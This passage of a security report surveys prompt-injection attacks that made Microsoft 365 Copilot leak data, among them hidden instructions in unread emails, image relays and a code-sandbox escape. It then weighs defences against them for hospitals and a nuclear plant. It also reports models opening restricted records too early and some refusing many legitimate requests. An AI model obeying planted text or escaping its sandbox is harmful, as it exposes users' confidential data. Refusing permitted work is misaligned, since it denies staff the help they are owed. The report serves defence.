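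Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. However, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Taler doesn't say whether there were any real victims.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, one year on. Each begins as EchoLeak did, with an email that the employee does not have to open, which Copilot retrieves when asked a routine question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of the three.

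The first attack sent data out through an image request that Bing relayed. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but required a click.

The second used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's servers followed the link when they processed the stored file in the background. In tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document, so an employee watching the chat window would have seen no sign of the leak.

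The third went through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs for tasks such as calculations. It runs them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6.

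As in the earlier cases, Copilot could access whatever the employee was permitted to see. Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft had fixed all of them by 15 November. When it published its findings, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

The researchers directed AI agents that devised tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. An attacker could also automate the search for ways to extract data, so an institution shouldn't count on an obscure route staying undiscovered.

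### Why closing one exit was not enough

| Attack | What the employee had to do | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Ask Copilot a question | Image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Click a link | Image request relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Ask Copilot a question | Direct connection from the code interpreter | 17 September 2026 |
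| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Ask Copilot a question | Background processing of a file Copilot had made | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Ask Copilot a question | Image request relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

In all five attacks, Copilot treated an outsider's words as instructions. Microsoft's fixes blocked particular routes for sending data out, but Copilot could still mistake outside text for instructions and still had access to private data. Two of Willison's three conditions therefore held after every fix, and the next researcher only had to find another route out.

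In three of the five routes, the data left in image requests that a Microsoft service relayed. A list of approved sites controls where the browser sends a request, but not where the approved site forwards it. To make such a list safe, somebody has to check whether each service on it can fetch outside addresses, and check again whenever one changes.

Data could leave by the other two routes only after Copilot gained two useful features, creating files and running code. According to Faisal, each new ability in the product's history became a new way for data to leave. The hospital assistants are gaining these abilities too, and Hokkaido's already runs code and handles files.

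Other researchers found different ways to attack Copilot in 2026. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, used a malicious document to open a channel through which an attacker could keep sending it instructions and reading its replies. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, another leak that Varonis found and Microsoft patched.

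Researchers found the flaws first, Microsoft repaired them, and no victims are known. But the repairs were slow. EchoLeak took about four months to fix after it was discovered, and the image flaw in ReLeak stayed open for at least 12 weeks after Cato reported it. Customers had no way of knowing about either flaw during that time.

The lack of known victims is also fairly weak evidence that there were none. Employees see little sign of these attacks, and when a Microsoft service relays the data, the browser's traffic looks like ordinary traffic going to Microsoft. Microsoft is much better placed than its customers to search for past attacks.

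Cato and Varonis sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make such flaws sound alarming. Microsoft acknowledged and patched the flaws, so they were real. But the companies' demonstrations, like the early ones on Bing Chat, give no success rate.

### What carries over to a closed network

All of these cases concern a commercial cloud product. There is little public evidence from isolated institutions, probably in part because researchers lack access to their systems, so any comparison has to rest mostly on how the systems are built. A researcher can buy a Copilot subscription, attack their own account and report the result to a company that is used to receiving such reports, but they can test a nuclear plant's document assistant only if the operator invites them.

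Willison's first two conditions hold on-premises much as they do in the cloud, but a closed network removes many of the ways data can leave. An assistant with no route to the internet can't use Bing or Teams as a relay, and a file it creates can't trigger a request from Microsoft's servers. If its code sandbox fails, the code still can't connect to an attacker's machine outside the network. This blocks every route in the table for a stranger whose only access is an email address.

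Isolating an assistant's server from the internet keeps data in only if the staff computers are isolated too. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser made the first request for the image used to leak the data. If a hospital isolates the server but physicians use the assistant from computers that can reach the internet, firewall rules on the server will not stop a request from a physician's browser, and a test of only the server's connections will not detect it. Whether data could leave this way depends on whether the chat window loads outside images and on what the hospital lets those computers connect to.

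A flaw like the code interpreter's would also be serious on a closed network, where a program that escaped its sandbox would reach the hospital's internal systems instead of the internet. There is no evidence of a fault in the restricted environment where Hokkaido's assistant runs code, but Microsoft had promised complete isolation, and only a deliberate attack showed that the promise was wrong.

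#### Exits inside the building

Colleagues on a closed network still need channels for sharing information, and an assistant can misuse those channels. Suppose a contractor's report in the invented plant contains hidden instructions to copy related technical details into any work order. When an engineer asks about a pump, the assistant retrieves the report along with some documents that require engineering clearance, then drafts a work order containing restricted text. The engineer approves the order without reading all of it, and everyone who can see work orders can now read that text, perhaps including the contractor who wrote the report.

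An assistant's answer in a group conversation can leak data, because it may draw on files that the person asking could open and the others could not. A firewall would not block the leak, since no data leaves the network. Internal email and shared folders carry the same risk.

These exits help only someone who already has some access to the plant's systems, such as a contractor with a limited account, an employee without clearance or an intruder using a stolen password. That is an improvement on the cloud cases, where anyone able to send an email could collect the data, but it is less reassuring for a nuclear operator, who already worries about insiders.

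The assistant can still leak only what the person asking is allowed to see, provided the system applies permissions correctly. It can't copy the plant's physical-security documents into this engineer's work order, but it could if the head of security asked the question. An attacker therefore gains the most by getting a planted document to the people with the widest access.

Data can also leave a closed network in two stages. The assistant moves restricted text into a report or ticket, and a member of staff later sends that document to a supplier or regulator as part of normal work. The sender is allowed to email the recipient and has no reason to suspect the attachment. In the ReLeak tests, data in a generated file left within eight minutes. Restricted text in a maintenance report could stay there for months before somebody sends it out, long after the hospital or plant has deleted the chat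 that produced the report.

Some institutions also keep a few approved outside connections, such as Saint-Luc's gateway to a private cloud. Nothing suggests that an attacker could misuse that gateway, but Teams and Bing were approved connections too, and Microsoft had good reasons for approving them. An institution with such a gateway needs to know what the service at the other end will do with a request, including whether that service will forward the request elsewhere.

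## Defences against injected instructions

Restricting the channels through which data can leave limits what a hijacked assistant can leak. An institution can also try to prevent the hijacking. Developers can mark outside text and train the model not to follow instructions in it, run a separate program that detects and blocks attacks, or design the assistant so that outside text never determines which actions it takes. The first two approaches make an attack less likely to work. Careful design can rule out some actions altogether, though it has usually reduced the assistant's usefulness more than the other approaches.

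Researchers call the share of ordinary tasks an assistant still completes with a defence in place its utility. Utility matters as much as the attack success rate, because an assistant that refuses every request is safe from injection but useless to a nurse.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes outside text so that the model can recognise it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried three versions at Microsoft, each with an instruction telling the model never to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so every part of the text carries the mark. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a simple code that a capable model can read.

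The tests of these defences used 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standing order alone made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the attack success rate from roughly 60% to about 30%. When the model was summarising, datamarking cut the rate to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero.

Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns which delimiters a system uses can add them to the hostile text.

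The keyword test was easy because an order to print a stray word has nothing to do with summarising a document. A hostile contractor's report would more likely contain an instruction that resembles plant work. Another reason for caution is that, according to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), spotlighting worked mainly because the inserted marks broke hostile phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the marks made the injected instructions harder for the model to read, but the model hadn't really learned to treat instructions and data differently.

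### Training the model to ignore planted orders

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the model separate channels for instructions and data. Ordinary software assembles each query, uses reserved markers to show where the data begins, and removes any imitations of those markers from the data. The researchers trained the model to answer only the real request, using examples with extra instructions in the data.

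With the defence in place, each hand-written attack tested succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that used the model's weights to search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without the defence.

StruQ's training shows the model only good answers. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added bad ones. Each training example has an input x containing a planted instruction, a good answer g that deals with the user's request, and a bad answer b that obeys the planted text. Training reduces this quantity:

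loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(g|x) / π₀(g|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ] )

Here π(g|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives the good answer, and π₀(g|x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The two models are identical when training starts, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

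SecAlign cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to zero and of most automated ones to below 10%, but it can make a model much less useful, which was not apparent at first. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version 6.2%.

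The training examples had nearly always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever came last, which in an agent's context was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

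Hospitals that run open-weight models, or their suppliers, can apply such training themselves. But Chen and colleagues assume that the surrounding software labels outside text correctly, so the training would not protect against mislabelled messages like those in LivePI's group chats.

#### An assistant trained for one profession

*SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) hardens an assistant for security analysts, who routinely read material written by attackers. It gives the model rules specific to the job, such as never running a command found in a file under analysis, and trains it to prefer answers that follow them. The system also cleans its inputs and updates its rules when testers find new attacks.

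The average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 4.3%. Accuracy on harmless security work rose from 91.5% to 95.1%, probably because the training also covered that work. Answers took about 23% longer. When the team removed parts one at a time, removing the job-specific rules raised attack success the most, to 18.9%.

The 4.3% rate is probably too low. The training set and the main test set each had 51,750 examples, which suggests that the same attacks were used in both. On four kinds of attack that were not in the training data, the rate was 7.9%, still far below the 50.5% for a model with general safety training. Ali and colleagues do not name their base model, so other teams would struggle to reproduce the result. A hospital could write rules for its own work in the same way, but it would have to test them on clinical documents.

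### Screening for attacks

A filter is usually a smaller model that labels text as harmless or hostile. It can check documents entering the retrieval corpus, passages entering the context, or answers leaving the model. Institutions like filters because they can add one without changing the main model. But a filter can miss an attack, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found 13 products of this kind in 2024 and could test seven. They built a set of 500 prompts, 379 hostile and 121 harmless, for four imaginary applications, including a banking chatbot and a translation tool. For comparison, they also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same job as the filters. The table gives the results when each filter also received the application's standing instructions.

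| Filter | Hostile prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 70.9% | 14.0% | 0.31 |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 56.2% | 36.3% | 1.60 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 48.0% | 7.4% | 0.35 |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 45.3% | 14.8% | 0.06 |
| Vigil | 41.6% | 4.1% | 2.64 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 31.9% | 9.9% | 0.25 |
| LangKit, canary scanner | 13.9% | 0% | 0.71 |
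| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.9% | 85.9% | 0.75 |

The seventh product, Rebuff, took minutes per prompt in this test and timed out. GPT-3.5 caught nearly everything by calling nearly everything hostile.

Results also depended on the source of the attacks. Lakera Guard missed none of the prompts from one automated attack generator and 83% of those from another, whose most common attack types included indirect injection. The groups of prompts were small, and the products may have improved in the two years since. Most of the prompts were of the kind a user types into a chat window, so the study is only a rough guide to how well filters detect an instruction hidden in a long report.

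False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If a share h of documents is hostile, and a filter catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(hostile | alarm) = r × h / ( r × h + f × (1 − h) )

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 documents, of which ten are hostile. At the rates in the table, Lakera Guard would catch about seven of the ten and flag about 1,400 harmless documents. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

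That estimate is pessimistic because Palit and Woods wrote some of the harmless prompts to resemble attacks. On a public set of simpler prompts, Lakera Guard caught about the same share of attacks as on theirs but flagged only 0.7% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, the hospital would get about 70 false alarms, and one alarm in 11 would be real. Palit and Woods suspect that some products had been trained on the public set, so the false-alarm rate for a new document collection could fall between the two measured rates or outside them.

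Filters are especially hard to use in nuclear plants because plant procedures are full of legitimate orders. Ali and colleagues saw a similar problem in security work. A filter that looked for statistically unusual text cut accuracy on harmless tasks from 91.5% to 75.0%, because genuine logs and malware samples looked like attacks. It still let 45.8% of the attacks through.

### Separating planning from reading

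In the design approach, developers assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and therefore split the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program listing the steps. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves reading a document, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model and stores the answer as a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but never receives its contents. Planted text can influence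 the variable's contents but can't add a step to the program.

If the program already includes sending an email, hostile text could still change what the email says or, in some plans, who receives it. CaMeL therefore tags each variable with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags against the institution's rules before each tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how such labels combine. If a summary draws on documents x and y, then

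readers(summary) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(summary) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only people cleared for both documents may read a summary of them, and anyone who could have written to either document may have influenced the summary. In the invented plant, if a summary covers a report open to all staff and a procedure restricted to engineers, only engineers may read it. No model decides who may read the summary, so clever wording can't change the restriction.

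The FIDES system allows a sensitive action only if untrusted text played no part in choosing it, and allows information to be sent only if every recipient may read it. It hides untrusted text from the planner, much as CaMeL does. If the planner needs information about a document, it can send the reading model a question and receive only a yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on, but FIDES completed far fewer tasks, averaging 50% across the four AgentDojo environments compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. With the same rules, the ordinary agent completed only 42%, so FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding the text. A stronger model also helped. In the travel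 tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

The perfect score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A plant has no list of attacks to work from, so somebody has to decide whether a contractor's report stays untrusted after an engineer reviews it or a colleague pastes half of it into an internal memo.

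#### Newer versions

Researchers disagree about how much utility is lost with CaMeL, partly because they run it with different rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss comparatively modest. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules switched on, but utility collapsed. With the rules off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on one model. The same paper introduces a successor, RANDORI, which achieved near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. If other teams can repeat that result outside the benchmark, the main objection to this family of defences will be much weaker.

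Splitting work among several agents creates a new weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents protected by CaMeL to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent handled the database text safely as a variable, but then pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the data to an outsider.

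The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced utility, though only modestly with the strongest models. The constructed attack is a better argument for adopting it than the tiny gap between 0.2% and zero. CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the whole plan before it runs.

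None of these designs deals well with a user who asks the assistant to do what a document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that four separately built systems all had trouble with such requests or with attacks that only changed the text of an answer. When the user authorises a document's instructions, tracking where they came from is no longer enough to decide whether to obey them. Such requests are routine in a nuclear plant, where much of the work is following procedures.

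### INFUSE, a comparison under one roof

These results come from different models, tasks and attacks, so their headline figures are a poor basis for ranking the defences. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences under similar conditions. Its benchmark has 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing a bug, organising files or setting up a server. The agent works in a sealed environment and issues one command at a time. The team wrote 56 attacks that try, for example, to steal passwords, alter data or install malicious software, and hid them in places such as files, file names and program output.

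In tests of 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, attacks compromised agents without defences in 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-4o-mini produced this figure by reading the record of each run and judging whether the planted text had influenced the agent. Automatic checks for physical traces, such as an altered file, gave 15.4%. The true rate may be higher than 19.6%, because GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of 60 compromised runs in a sample that people also judged.

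Individual models were compromised in 3.2% to 41.9% of runs. The lowest rate was Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs while completing the user's task in 94.3% of them, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would usually have missed the compromise.

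The team then compared five defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. The starting rate was high because the team chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Reminds the model after every step to follow only the user's request | 14.3% |
| Delimiter isolation | Puts labelled markers around all outside text | 25.7% |
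| Input transformation | Has a model paraphrase outside text as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Filters outside text | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Filters outside text | 44.0% |

The warning worked best, although it takes the least compute. This is surprising because Hines and colleagues found that a warning alone barely helped GPT-3.5. The models tested here are newer, and INFUSE repeats its warning after every step, but the study doesn't show which of these made the difference. Paraphrasing increased attack success on two models. The two filters did poorly, but they are general chat-safety products, so a filter built for injected instructions might do better.

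The effect on utility varied widely. Instructional hardening raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's utility by 42 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 17. An institution therefore has to test a defence on the model it runs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, for four of the five models, the three defences without a filter ran on only seven of the ten tasks.

In a further test, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A control inspired by CaMeL made no clear difference on any of five models. This second result is only weak evidence about CaMeL itself, because Nguyen and colleagues built a rule check on the agent's commands but left out CaMeL's separate reading model. The agent therefore still read the hostile text and planned its next step from it. The result does suggest that adding a rule check to an agent with free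 access to a command line is no substitute for redesigning the agent. Hokkaido's assistant opens files and runs code, so it resembles INFUSE's agents more than Saint-Luc's assistant does.

### What a score on a fixed test means

Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, have defeated many defences that did well on fixed tests. A fixed test uses a set list of attacks, most of them written before the defence existed. Real attackers can change their text until something works, as participants did in the public competition.

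On one set of simple tasks, standard attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a defended Llama model, while an automated attack tailored to the model succeeded 47.1% of the time. The tailored attack needed access to the model's weights, which an outsider would not normally have if a hospital had trained the model privately. But the Meta-SecAlign models are free to download, so if an institution installs one unchanged, attackers can practise on an exact copy.

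A low score on a fixed test is evidence that a defence stops careless or recycled attacks, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve. This applies to both the 14.3% for instructional hardening and the 4.3% for SecureCAI.

The results showing zero successful attacks against FIDES and CaMeL are more dependable, because the interpreter enforces its rules regardless of what the hostile text contains. Both defences can still fail if somebody labels a document wrongly, writes a rule too loosely or leaves a bug in the interpreter, and they cover only the actions that the rules address.

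### One hostile report in the invented plant

Suppose a contractor's report on the feedwater pump contains a hidden instruction to email a restricted maintenance procedure to the contractor's account on the plant's internal network. An engineer asks the assistant to summarise recent reports on the pump and send the summary to a supervisor, and the assistant's search returns the contractor's report.

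A filter on the nightly batch is the first defence that could stop the attack. It scans the extracted text, so it can find words that are invisible on the page. But it might well miss this instruction, because a request to send somebody a procedure looks like ordinary work in a nuclear plant. A filter on outgoing email could also detect the procedure's text and hold the message.

If the report gets past the filter, marking and training make the model less likely to follow its instructions. The earlier made-up figures gave the attack a 0.45% chance of success per question (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). If the filter stops 70% of hostile reports and training makes the model a tenth as likely to obey, the chance falls to 0.27 × 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.0135%, about one question in 7,400. This assumes that the model is no more likely to obey a report that gets past the filter than any other hostile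 report. A skilled attacker would aim for wording that both gets past the filter and works on the model.

With a design like CaMeL's, the planning model receives only the engineer's request. It writes a program that finds the reports, has the reading model summarise them, and emails the result to the supervisor. The program has no step that fetches the procedure or emails the contractor, and the hidden instruction can't add one. If the search returned the procedure and some of its text ended up in the summary, the labels would still prevent the email from going to anyone without engineering clearance.

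The reading model may still follow instructions in the report. It could write that the seal was undamaged, leave out a crack that another contractor found, or return nothing. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an email with an instruction to return an empty summary. The plant could require every part of an outgoing message to come from trusted text, but then the assistant could not email a summary of any contractor's report.

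The summary could even include a request for the supervisor to send the contractor the procedure. The supervisor might then send it, although the assistant itself would have taken no forbidden action.

For most questions in a hospital or plant, the user reads the assistant's answer, and no email or work order is involved. In the version Costa and colleagues tested, FIDES checks its rules before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. A false statement about a pump seal would therefore reach an engineer without breaking any rule.

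## Restricted documents shown to the wrong reader

An assistant can disclose restricted text even when no one has planted an instruction. An employee asks an ordinary question, the search engine returns the best-matching passages, and one of them comes from a document the employee has no right to open. The passage itself contains nothing to indicate that the model should leave it out of the answer.

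Because relevance scores take no account of clearance, Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition into the definition of a safe search. For a question q from user u, the search should return

{ d : relevance(q, d) > θ and permit(u, d) }

which means every passage d that scores above some cut-off θ and that the user may read. They tested a shared collection of 300 artificial documents, divided equally among finance, engineering and legal departments. In 300 trials, a member of one department asked about another's documents. When the search engine checked only relevance, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage. With the permission check none did, and the check took about 19 milliseconds.

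A result of zero was almost guaranteed because ordinary software applied the rule and every document was correctly labelled. The test is more useful for showing how badly an unchecked search performs and how little overhead the check adds. The check also withstood 90 questions written to make the system bypass its rules.

### Before the search, after it, or in the prompt

An institution can apply permissions before the search, so that the engine searches only passages the reader may open. It can search everything and discard forbidden passages before sending the rest to the model. Or it can give the model everything and instruct it to keep certain text from certain people.

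Discarding forbidden passages after the search can be safe, but it loses answers. The engine fetches a fixed number of candidates, and if most are forbidden, few or none remain. In Arceo and Narsing's test of this method, the search found all the right passages in a collection of 100, 10% of them in a collection of 1,000, and 0.2% in a collection of 50,000. The data was artificial, so a real collection may lose fewer, but it would lose them for the same reason. Databases that apply the permission rule during the search avoid this problem.

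Other researchers consider late filtering unsafe as well. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 studies of defences for RAG, cites Namboothiri's finding that systems which retrieve first and filter later exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with late filtering, probably because they counted only what remained after the filter. Namboothiri requires that the reader have permission to see a passage before it enters the list of candidates. A forbidden passage on that list may still reach a log or another model that reorders the results, so the stricter standard makes sense for a nuclear plant.

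#### An engineer and a contractor ask the same question

Suppose an engineer and an outside contractor at the invented plant both ask why the feedwater pump's seal failed last winter. The cause, a misaligned shaft, is recorded only in an analysis that requires engineering clearance. The engineer may read 9.9 million of the ten million passages, while the contractor may read 20,000, drawn from 2,000 documents about the repair job.

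| Where the plant applies permissions | Engineer's answer | Contractor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Names the misaligned shaft | Describes the damage and the repair, but not the cause |
| After the search | Names the misaligned shaft | Probably finds nothing |
| In an instruction to the model | Names the misaligned shaft | Depends on how well the model keeps the secret |

If the engine fetches 40 candidates and then filters them by permission, the engineer keeps 40 × 0.99, or about 40, and the contractor keeps 40 × 0.002, or 0.08 on average. This assumes permission and relevance are unrelated. The contractor's documents are about this pump, so the contractor would keep more than that, but those documents would still compete for the 40 places with everything else the plant has written about the pump.

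Even with the best design, someone has to decide what the assistant tells a contractor when it withholds restricted documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists three options: refuse the question, answer from the permitted documents and say so, or ask the user to narrow the question. The second is the most helpful, but telling the user that restricted documents exist already discloses a little. The Nordic nuclear operators were prepared to reveal a title at most. In a hospital, a patient may want to keep even the existence of a psychiatric record private.

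### Telling the model to keep a secret

An instruction is the weakest of the three because the forbidden text is already in the context, where it can influence every word the model writes. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then asked the models for harmless, unrelated text and trained a separate program to guess the number from it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the program guessed all four digits correctly 82% of the time.

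The models leaked the value they were protecting largely by avoiding it. A more elaborate confidentiality instruction made the leak worse. On Opus 4.6, the program guessed individual digits correctly about 5% of the time under a one-line instruction, no better than chance, and 64% of the time under a long one.

This attack works only if the attacker has practised on the same model and knows the secret's length, and if the instruction names the protected item. Two of the eight models never leaked above chance when the secret had four or more digits. A nosy colleague is unlikely to go to this trouble, but a refusal is still poor evidence that nothing has leaked. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found something similar in stories. Five leading models never wrote the secret word, but a second model could often pick out the right story from its themes, up to 79% of the time compared with 50% by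 guessing.

Models also misjudge what a user is entitled to. *SudoBench* (2026) gives them pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, along with information about the user's rights. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), the model has to look up the rules and the user's rights itself. The best of 11 model configurations correctly handled both the permitted and the forbidden version of a task in 59.8% of cases.

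In 78.3% of the violations Zhao and Lin recorded, the model opened a protected record before checking whether the user was entitled to it. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions made despite having enough evidence. Two GPT-6.2 configurations seldom opened records too early, but refused 32% to 45% of legitimate requests. An assistant like Hokkaido's, which chooses which files to open, could open records too early or refuse legitimate requests if its software did not already limit what it can reach.

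Better instructions help. When Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, each model's success rate on 12 tasks with restricted records rose to at least 97%. Zhao and Lin still present the model's judgement as an addition to technical controls. A model trained to filter by role also has no obvious advantage over simple software. In one test that Liu and colleagues review, such a model scored 0.89 on a combined measure of accuracy, while a fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

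### When the permissions themselves are wrong

A permission check before the search can only enforce existing permissions, which most institutions have accumulated over decades. Somebody may have opened a folder to all staff for one project in 2014 and never restricted it again. This did little harm when employees had to know the folder existed to find it. An assistant that searches by meaning brings up the folder's contents whenever they fit an employee's question, and the permission check allows it because the folder is still open to all staff.

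The only full solution is to correct the permissions, which is slow work with a million documents. In the meantime, an institution can block the assistant from folders whose permissions are in doubt. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends a Microsoft setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot.

Permissions also go out of date. A search index often keeps its own copy of them from when the document entered the collection. If a plant reclassifies a drawing on Monday and the index updates on Friday, the assistant applies the old permissions for four days. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on ownership labels never changing after a document enters the collection, which no hospital can promise.

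To measure the effect of faulty labels, Liu and colleagues removed the permission labels from an eighth of their test documents. When the system treated unlabelled documents as open, the models copied passages from between 9% and 13% of the documents that should have been closed. When it treated them as closed, copying fell to zero and answers to ordinary questions became slightly worse. This precaution doesn't help when a label is present but wrong.

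Some disclosures happen even when every permission is correct. Suppose a hospital's staff may read a clinic's appointment times, a rota showing who was absent, and an anonymous case report. An assistant that retrieves all three can work out which colleague the report describes. Information-flow labels like those in FIDES wouldn't prevent this, because anyone allowed to read all three documents is also allowed to read a summary of them. A person could already make the same connection, but only by thinking to look in all three places. Hospitals can reduce the risk by limiting a search to the current patient, as Saint-Luc does. A plant can't easily limit searches this way if it wants its engineers to find patterns across thousands of reports.

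### Copilot and the confidential emails

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that customers had set it to exclude. Organisations can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that keeps labelled items out of Copilot's answers, but a coding error stopped the rule from working for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft described it in service notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros. The site pointed out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder would have been an easy test.

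The fault let the assistant process confidential emails that customers had barred it from processing. Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is a fair description, since the affected emails were the user's own, and nobody is known to have read a colleague's mail. But once a confidential email is in the assistant's context, the employee may unknowingly forward part of it in a summary, and an attacker can reach it with injected instructions like EchoLeak's.

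A hospital might set a similar rule to keep psychiatric notes away from its assistant. The Copilot case is a good reason to test such a rule with dummy records everywhere real ones can be stored, and to repeat the test after each update.

### Copying a collection by asking questions

A user can also try to extract as much of the retrieval corpus as possible. In 2024, Shenglai Zeng and colleagues showed that a user with no inside knowledge of a RAG system could get the model to repeat retrieved passages word for word. Several teams then developed ways to choose questions that would each retrieve new passages.

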